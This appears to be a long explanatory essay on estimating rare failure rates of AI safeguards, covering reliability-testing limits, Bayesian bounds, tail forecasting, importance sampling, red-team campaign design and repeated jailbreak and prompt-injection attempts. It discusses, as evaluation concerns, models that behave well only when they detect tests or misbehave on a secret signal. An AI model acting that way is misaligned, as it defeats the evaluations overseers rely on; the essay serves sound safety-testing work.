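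The difficulty is worse if the model can recognise tests. Suppose the approver initially gives a 50% chance that the model is safe, 48% that it is openly unsafe and 2% that it behaves well only when it detects a test. A long clean run practically eliminates the openly unsafe hypothesis. The probability that the model is hiding its behaviour rises to 2/52, or nearly 4%, and stays there however many prompts the testers add, because the model would score perfectly under either remaining hypothesis. Kaur's related point about information is that the number of answers matters much less if one decision by the model determines them all. The approver would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

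### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Software engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but such systems were so expensive that developers could rarely test more than ten.

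Butler and Finelli also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the process. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. They extrapolated that trend and estimated that the program would need 23 bugs removed to be reliable enough, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so each later improvement takes longer.

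Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should predict after a clean run. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they derived this probability of surviving another *t* hours after *t*~0~ hours without failure:

*t*~0~ / (*t* + *t*~0~)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours. An observer needs strong evidence from other sources to justify greater optimism.

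Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could usually fill such a large gap. A developer might argue, for example, that its methods have always produced reliable software. If ten previous projects all succeeded and an observer began with no opinion about the methods, the chance that the next project will succeed is 11/12, about 92%. That is encouraging, but far too low for a system that must almost never fail.

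Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to about 16 months. The assistant partly fits this exception because it receives only 100 serious misuse attempts a day and its developer can run many tests at once. At 1,000 tests a second, 22 billion tests would take about eight months.

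Even with fast testing, the developer would need billions of realistic, sufficiently different attempts and a grader that makes almost no mistakes. A test also can't show whether a harmful answer would have led to a catastrophe. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap simulation had made much longer tests possible, but noted that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then become the main limit. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford.

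In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this experience to AI. They argue that random testing and red-teaming give very low confidence in learned systems, and that critical uses require different engineering, not just more tests. They recommend surrounding the model with components that engineers can verify more thoroughly, such as a guard that checks the model's actions as it runs.

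### Starting from a limited claim

If test results must be combined with a prior belief, a developer could get almost any answer by choosing a convenient belief. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this freedom. The approver states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

Suppose experience with earlier versions makes the approver 75% confident that the assistant's safeguard fails at most once in 7,300 attempts, ten times better than required. The approver has no view on how the remaining 25% is distributed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the worst case. It puts the whole 75% at exactly one in 7,300 and the whole 25% just above the limit of one in 730, where a bad safeguard is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. Write *g* for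 the better rate, *b* for the limit and *θ* for the initial confidence. After *n* clean attempts, the approver's confidence that the safeguard meets the limit is at least:

*θ*(1 − *g*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

| Initial confidence in one failure per 7,300 | Clean attempts needed for 95% confidence in one per 730 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1,500 |
| 50% | 2,390 |
| 10% | 4,170 |

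Good prior evidence therefore cuts about 700 trials from the 2,200 that the rule of three requires, while poor prior evidence nearly doubles the number. The approver can see how much the conclusion depends on the initial claim.

This only partly answers the results from 1993. If the approver were 75% confident that catastrophes happen at a tenth of the permitted rate of 1.4 × 10^-10 per attempt, reaching 95% confidence would still take about 15 billion clean trials. A few thousand would leave confidence at 75%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, accept that for very high reliability the prior claims strongly influence the result, so an approver must have good grounds for them.

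Salako and Zhao also consider trials that may not be independent. In one example, an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear protection program has no faults. Suppose the assessor also sees a 5% chance that failures come in clusters. By their formula, confidence that the program meets its limit cannot exceed about 93%, because a faulty program whose failures come in long clusters could pass any number of tests.

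If the assessor believes that failures are very rare but not impossible, a longer run without failures can eventually reduce confidence, because even a very good program should fail sometimes. After enough perfect results, it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or the scoring is missing failures.

### A certificate that bounds an average

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical tests to certify AI systems under laws such as the EU AI Act. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions to test. For an automatic braking system, the conditions might include glare, scratches on the camera lens and electronic noise. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate is below the limit.

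The test has two levels. For one image of a pedestrian, the developer creates many slightly altered versions and records how confident the network is in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the developer can fit a normal curve to them and estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. The developer repeats this for a random sample of images and averages the estimates. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, then bounds how far the sample average is likely to be from the true average.

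The certificate therefore bounds the average failure rate over the declared conditions, not the worst case. Suppose 999 of 1,000 images never cause an error and the other causes one every time it is altered. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so the system would pass a limit of 0.14% if the sampling error were small enough, but a worst-case requirement would reject it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the method does not cover deliberate attacks. The method also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the network misses in the original image doesn't count as a failure.

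The proposed figures are also hard to achieve. Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one in a billion for the braking example but do not report results from a real system. Even if every estimated failure rate were zero, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2 × 10^18 images to establish that limit with 99% confidence. The exact bound for a run without failures would require about 4.6 billion. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it allows for widely varying scores even when all the observed scores are close to zero.

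The estimates for individual inputs may not be accurate enough either. In a test with typing errors, the method estimated that a language model's answer would remain stable 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is larger than the assistant's permitted failure rate. The formal guarantee also applies only when scores follow a normal distribution, and in such tests they often did not. The proposal is better suited to measuring ordinary reliability under moderate limits than to ruling out rare disasters.

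### Stopping a test early

A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A safeguard that fails once in 7,300 attempts is ten times better than the assistant needs, but it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,200 attempts. A very poor safeguard may fail several times in the first hundred attempts, and finishing the test would then waste money.

A sequential test handles both cases by updating the likelihood ratio after every trial. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. Suppose the approver compares an unsafe failure rate of one in 730 with a safe rate of one in 7,300, and tolerates about a 5% chance of a wrong decision whichever rate is true. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten, and each success reduces it by about 0.12%. The approver accepts the safeguard when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio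 reaches 19.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| No failures | Accept after about 2,390 attempts |
| One failure | Accept after about 4,250 attempts if no more occur |
| Two failures in the first 1,350 attempts | Reject at once |

A safeguard that fails once in 50 attempts would typically be rejected after about 100. A safeguard that never fails needs slightly more attempts than under the rule of three, so the saving comes mainly from rejecting bad safeguards early. The developer must set the stopping rule in advance. If developers could restart a 2,200-attempt test after every failure, a safeguard with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing each test and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

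Developers who have fixed the fault have a reason to restart the test. Littlewood and Wright argued in 1997 that keeping the earlier results and assuming the repair made no difference is more cautious. Salako and Muhammad illustrate this rule with software that must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely would require 4,602 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 9,229, including the failed demand.

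Salako and Muhammad then keep only a few probabilities from that initial belief and assume the worst about the rest. In one version, the totals rise to 46,861 without a failure and 52,320 with one. Under some other limited beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure is enough, because the assessor never had grounds to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.

Even Littlewood and Wright's rule may not be cautious enough for AI. It protects against a repair that has no effect, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can also introduce a new fault and make a system much less reliable. Retraining a model to correct one answer may change its answers to many other prompts, so the developer can't assume that the earlier successes are still evidence of reliability.

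## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

When the imaginary assistant's safeguard stops an attempt, a pass-or-fail test records a pass, whether the safeguard would stop that attempt every time or only 99 times in 100. Developers can learn more by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. They can also test dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then correct for the difference. Both methods can estimate failure rates far lower than a failure-free test of the same length could establish, but they depend on additional assumptions.

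### From a probability to a score

Jones and colleagues start with what they call a query's elicitation probability, the share of the model's answers to that query that show the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one exact piece of text, a developer can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without sampling many answers.

They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

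score = −log(−log *p*)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in ten gives −0.83, and one in two gives 0.37. The conversion is useful because of a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in nearly a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume these scores follow the same pattern. They support the assumption mainly with experiments, since their theoretical argument is an analogy with how language models improve during training.

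### Extending the line

Let *S* be the share of queries that score above *s*. In the upper tail, the assumption is that log *S* = *as* + *b*, where *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then look for *Q*, the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* equals 1/*n*, so:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

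Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, rearranging gives:

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print the formula with log *n* − *b* in the brackets, which doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* gives it with log *n* + *b*.

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. By the usual convention, the highest score represents one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest represents one in 100. If the elicitation probability is one in 10,000 for the highest-scoring query and one in a million for the tenth, then *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −19.52.

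| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.51, so *Q* is −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68), or −1.41. Converting back gives a probability of 1.7%. With the printed sign, the answer would be 99.6%, which is plainly wrong for a model whose riskiest test query fails once in 10,000 tries.

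### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, which suit different approval criteria.

| Measure | Value in the example | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries | About 1.7% for 100,000 queries | Worst-case requirement |
| Behaviour frequency: the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | One in 2.6 million for a threshold of 10% | Tail limit |
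| Aggregate risk: the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of *n* queries once | About 12% for 100,000 queries | Average, or a cap on how often failures happen |

The worst-query risk is weaker than a true worst-case requirement because it covers only a random sample of queries. The aggregate risk depends on the average elicitation probability, which is about 1.3 in a million if the line holds throughout the tail. The aggregate risk reaches 12% because many small risks add up, even though the riskiest query will probably fail only about once in 60 tries. An approver who looked only at the worst query would miss this accumulated risk.

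### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten.

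The worst-query forecasts were clearly better than the baseline. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline, and they were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72%. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000.

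The method's average error in estimating behaviour frequency was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, the average errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword that would indicate the information. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they covered at most 10,000 queries.

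They also forecast whether unusual instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's, so the method can work without an attacker. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do when given real tools.

### When the line is misleading

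The most serious problem is a kind of failure that the test sample doesn't contain. In the example, suppose one query in 10,000 is of a special kind that the model fails half the time. A test of 999 queries has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The line would still forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 queries, but about ten of those queries would be of the special kind, and the chance of at least one failure would be over 99% instead of 12%. The upper bound from a clean run is more cautious here, because special queries could make up as much as 0.3% of the total and still be absent from a test of 999.

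*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* separates this error from two others. One is random noise in the highest test scores, which usually makes forecasts from Jones and colleagues' procedure too high. The other arises when the tail curves, and can make forecasts too high or too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the other 2,050. This test is the closest thing to an independent replication, and it suggests that the procedure's mild tendency to overestimate doesn't hold for real user prompts.

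The same work proposes training a model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. However, when the researchers left out a safeguard and kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout training, the forecast improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. An approver therefore has to check how much risk the forecast predicts as well as how accurate it is.

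### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes which cases the developer tests. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in real use and *R*(*x*) its probability in the test, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the case causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. After *N* tests, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*)

Each failure counts less if the developer tested that kind of case more often than it occurs.

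Suppose 1% of the misuse attempts on the imaginary assistant use a disguise that defeats the safeguard 5% of the time, and the safeguard stops all the others. The true failure rate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A test of 2,000 ordinary draws would contain about 20 disguised attempts and one failure, which is too few for a precise estimate. The developer instead makes half of the 2,000 attempts disguised and sees 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is:

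50 × 0.02/2,000 = 0.05%

The typical error is about 14% of that figure. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 attempts to do as well.

This estimate is below the assistant's limit of one failure in 730 attempts, but it is not an upper bound. A single failure among the undisguised attempts would have a weight of 1.98 and raise the estimate to about one in 670, which is over the limit. With no failures in 1,000 undisguised attempts, the developer can conclude only that their failure rate is probably below 0.3%, so it would need to test more of them too.

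*R*(*x*) must also be above zero wherever a failure can happen, so reweighting can't make up for a language that the developer never tests. A common precaution is to draw some of the tests from the real distribution. If a tenth of the tests come from it, no failure can have a weight above ten.

### Wu and Hilton's test on small models

Engineers used importance sampling on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and driverless cars, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), before researchers applied it to language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They fed random text to very small language models and asked how often a model would rank a chosen word fragment as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities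 ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The researchers measured them with 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the chosen fragment more likely. A third method, which didn't need to find such inputs, split the model's internal activity on each sampled input into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. It paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, then counted how many would produce the fragment. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

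The third approach is still interesting because searching for an input that causes a failure can be hopeless even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is impractical, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that waits for a secret signal before misbehaving could present a similar problem.

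Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the test and found that the ranking did not always hold. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero. The method that assumed independence tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when underestimates were much worse than overestimates, as they usually are for an approver worried about a catastrophe. A new method from Parulekar and Liu was generally better when the two errors mattered about equally.

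The method is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one case in ten reaches a first danger level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through six levels, the probability of reaching the last is one in a million. The tester keeps the cases that reach each level and generates similar ones to find some that reach the next.

### Newer methods for larger models

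Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They adjust the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. On five openly available models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It also addresses the main weakness in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because the developer no longer has to choose one exact sentence in advance. However, it requires access to the model's internals and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers.

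In the same study, testing one answer per query missed most of the queries that could produce harmful answers. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful queries, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the worst-query risk on held-out queries, but they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each question between the held-out set and the set used to make the forecast. Most of the held-out questions would therefore have appeared in the other set with different wording, so this was a weak test of forecasts for new kinds of query.

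Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that models' wrong answers to school mathematics problems clustered on a few inputs. In one type of problem, 82% of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers used a program that learned from early failures which inputs to test more often, and in the best case it reached the same precision with 156 times fewer runs. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same type of problem. But the program can't learn which inputs to test more often until a failure has occurred, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

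Multilevel splitting can work from a model's answers alone, without access to its internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long answers, with as few as 200 queries. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. Their prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users would get extremely long answers.

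### Adaptive stress testing

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the task of adaptive stress testing as finding the most probable sequence of events in a simulator that ends in a failure, such as a collision. A program changes the simulated conditions step by step and learns which changes bring a failure closer without making the sequence too improbable. Engineers have applied the approach to aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars.

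The result helps engineers decide what to fix first, since they can ignore a crash that requires a very unlikely sequence of events. It doesn't give the total failure rate. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million but 1,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million, the total is about one in 10,000. The method also depends on the simulator, which can't produce events that its designers left out.

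### Changed queries and adaptive attackers

All these estimates apply to a particular mix of queries. If the mix changes in a known way, a developer using importance sampling can reuse the old results with new weights. If disguised attempts on the assistant rise from 1% to 20% of queries, its estimated failure rate rises from 0.05% to 1%, about seven times the limit. For the straight-line forecast, the developer needs scores that represent the new mix. In the password game in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, taking the test prompts only from the mildest group more than quadrupled the squared forecast error.

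One way to get a realistic mix is to use past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes previewing a new model's behaviour by having it respond in realistic conversation contexts. According to AlgeriaTech News, the estimated rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true ones, but the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An assistant that answers 100 million requests a day could show an undetected behaviour almost 500 times a day. Past conversations also can't represent uses that become possible only with the new model.

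The risk from attackers who adapt is harder to estimate, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't. In the invented example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of success, so an attacker who finds it and sends it 100 times has about an 81% chance of getting a harmful answer. Rewording a query can help an attacker even more. In one case, Angell and colleagues estimated that the chance of a harmful answer rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15% after a program rephrased the query without trying to trick the model. To forecast the risk from such attacks, a developer would need a sample of what the attackers will try. The closest substitute before release is a deliberate search by a red team.

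## Spending a limited red-team budget

In an afternoon, a red team might find a phrase that triggers a failure thousands of ordinary tests would miss. But no developer can search everywhere, so someone has to decide which hazards the testers should spend their time on, and how much a search that finds nothing should count as evidence of safety.

### What a search can prove

A reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by the chance that the procedure would report such a failure in a system that can't fail that way. If that chance is one in 100, the finding multiplies by 100 the odds that the system can fail that way. A search that finds nothing barely changes those odds, because a rare failure is easy to miss.

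Developers still have to check each report. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic investigated a researcher's claim to have bypassed the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. It concluded that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Dividing the number of failures a red team finds by the number of prompts it sent does not give a meaningful failure rate, because the testers chose prompts they expected to work. If one team finds 12 ways past the assistant's safeguard and another finds four, the difference may come from the teams. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review backed by over 30 countries and international organisations, points out that results can depend heavily on who is in the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools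 the model can use. It adds that some studies question whether red-teaming gives reproducible results at all, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially if the team had little time or access.

### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

When an expert sends 100 probes and chooses each one based on the last answer, the probes are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To run a second independent trial, the developer has to start again with a different tester, or a different random seed for an automated search, and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this method in their own favour by counting each probe as a separate trial.

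Let *q*~1~ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*~0~ the probability that it finds one in an acceptably safe system. The second is above zero because an acceptable system can still fail occasionally. Each clean campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by:

(1 − *q*~0~)/(1 − *q*~1~)

If *q*~1~ is 0.9 and *q*~0~ is 0.1, one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. Kaur reports the base-2 logarithm of this factor, here 3.17 bits, so that evidence from several campaigns can be added. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about an unsafe rate of one in 1,000.

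Developers often publish an attack success rate, which resembles *q*~1~ alone and can be misleading. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.5. Five such results are weaker evidence than one clean result from the better kind of campaign. If the two rates are equal, a clean result provides no evidence of safety, however often the red team has succeeded before.

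### Positive controls

To estimate *q*~1~, the developer needs a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. Testers run the same campaign on it without knowing which system they have, and the developer records how often they find the flaw. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the detection rate, which is needed to judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

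A few control campaigns leave a wide margin of error. If testers find the flaw in nine of ten, the estimate is 0.9, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. At the lower end, with *q*~0~ still at 0.1, dividing the odds by 100 would take seven clean campaigns instead of three. Ten control campaigns could also cost more than the test they support, so it makes sense to reuse the results for later models as long as the procedure and the type of flaw stay the same.

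The control may be easier to break than the real system, for example if engineers deliberately trained an obvious flaw into it. The real system may also detect that it is being tested and not show a flaw that the control shows. In either case the measured *q*~1~ is too high, so the clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Kaur thinks *q*~0~ is harder to estimate, because the developer needs a system already known to be acceptable. A cautious upper limit can be enough. If *q*~1~ is 0.9, three clean campaigns divide the odds by at least 100 as long as *q*~0~ is no higher than about 0.53. The approver doesn't need to know whether *q*~0~ is 0.1 or 0.4, although a safe system is less likely to pass at 0.4.

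### Three hazards and fifteen campaigns

Suppose the assistant's approver wants clean campaigns to divide the odds that the system is unsafe by 100 for each of three hazards. This standard suits someone who starts with even odds and considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The detection rates below are invented. For manipulation, the rates for safe and unsafe assistants are close because even a safe assistant will sometimes write persuasive text that testers count as a failure.

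| Hazard | *q*~1~ | *q*~0~ | Clean campaigns needed | Chance that a safe system passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 73% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 43% |
| Manipulation of users | 0.9 | 0.85 | 12 | About 1 in 8 billion |

The three hazards need 23 campaigns, but the developer can pay for only 15. Splitting the 15 equally would be a poor choice because five clean campaigns would divide the odds by about 59,000 for weapons, far more than necessary, but by only 19 for cyberattacks and 8 for manipulation. Covering weapons and cyberattacks takes 11 campaigns and leaves four, too few for manipulation. Covering weapons and manipulation takes all 15 and leaves none for cyberattacks.

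The last column suggests dropping the plan to collect 12 clean results on manipulation, because even a safe system would almost never get through all 12 campaigns. The approver should cover the other two hazards and then choose among four ways to deal with manipulation.

Testers could improve the procedure by defining a failure more narrowly, so that ordinary persuasive writing no longer counts. If this changed the detection rates to 0.8 and 0.3, four clean campaigns would be enough, and the plan would fit the budget of 15. But a safe system would still have only a 24% chance of passing all four, and the developer would need new control tests to confirm the rates.

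The developer could also study how the assistant affects volunteers' opinions, or use ordinary software to stop it from sending unsolicited messages. The software restriction wouldn't depend on what the red team found.

The developer could reduce exposure by releasing the assistant to fewer people or without some of its features. This lowers the standard of evidence only if it reduces the possible harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. Halving the number of users would probably halve both, so the approver would need as much evidence as before. Removing automated messaging might prevent most of the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

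The approver could allow the assistant for other work but not for political or sales campaigns. The restriction has to be enforceable, because otherwise users could ignore it and the hazard would remain.

A plan also needs a rule for campaigns that find something. Each finding multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by *q*~1~/*q*~0~, which is nine for weapons. One finding therefore cancels one clean campaign, and five campaigns with a single finding provide the same evidence as three clean ones. Approvers who want to let clean campaigns offset a finding should decide so before testing starts. They may still refuse to release a system with a known route to a catastrophe, even if the odds that it is unsafe are low.

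### Success after many attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, by the same formula as for repeated failures.

This matters for how developers describe their safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards that led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic then added a classifier, a program that screens for such misuse, and it blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a large improvement, but if each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a persistent attacker would probably succeed within 100 attempts.

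Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, illustrate that real attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The success rates in the middle column come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
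|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The simplest explanation is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all tasks are immune and attacks on the rest succeed 2% of the time. The average is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the success rate is 43%, below the 63% that the formula gives for a uniform 1% rate. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts. Developers can't reliably calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one, so they have to measure it.

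Anthropic published such measurements for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An approver who saw only an average across both settings would badly overestimate the risk in the coding environment and underestimate it in the graphical interface.

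More recent cards also report red-team results in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", meaning a very serious way around the safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, uses almost the same words and reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Claude Opus 5 in every published test. To weigh the statements about jailbreaks, a reader would need to know how many independent campaigns the testers ran and how often they find such a flaw when there is one. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

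### Estimating what nobody has found

A red team usually finds new types of failure quickly at first and then more slowly. Plotting the number of types found against the effort spent gives a discovery curve. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that slower discovery does not mean everything has been found, so a flattening curve alone is not a good reason to stop. It cites a 1976 analysis of Shakespeare's vocabulary, which treated words as species and concluded that Shakespeare probably knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his known works.

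The types seen only once reveal how much remains. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw belongs to an unseen type is:

number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of draws

Suppose testers draw 1,000 realistic misuse attempts at random, and 40 get past an early version of the assistant's safeguard. The testers sort these 40 into nine types of failure, four of which occurred only once. Dividing those four by the 1,000 attempts gives an estimate that about 0.4% of future attempts would get through in a way nobody has seen. Even if the developer fixed all nine known types perfectly, the safeguard would still fail about three times as often as allowed.

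The estimate follows from the chance that a type first appears on draw *F* + 1. For a type with probability *p*, that chance is *p*(1 − *p*)^*F*, because the type must be absent from the first *F* draws and then appear on the next. The chance of seeing the type exactly once in *F* + 1 draws is (*F* + 1) times as large, because the single appearance could come at any of the draws. Dividing the expected number of types seen exactly once in those draws by *F* + 1 therefore gives the expected probability that draw *F* + 1 reveals a new type. *Forking* (2026) states this identity for independent draws from a fixed distribution.

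Estimating how many types remain is harder. A simple method, described in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), divides the number of types found by the share of failures that known types account for. In the example, four of the 40 failures were of types seen only once, so the known types cover about 90% of failures, and the estimated total is nine divided by 0.9, or ten types. The true total could be far higher if many types are very rare. Extending the discovery curve often seems to work well too, but according to the same paper nobody has justified it theoretically.

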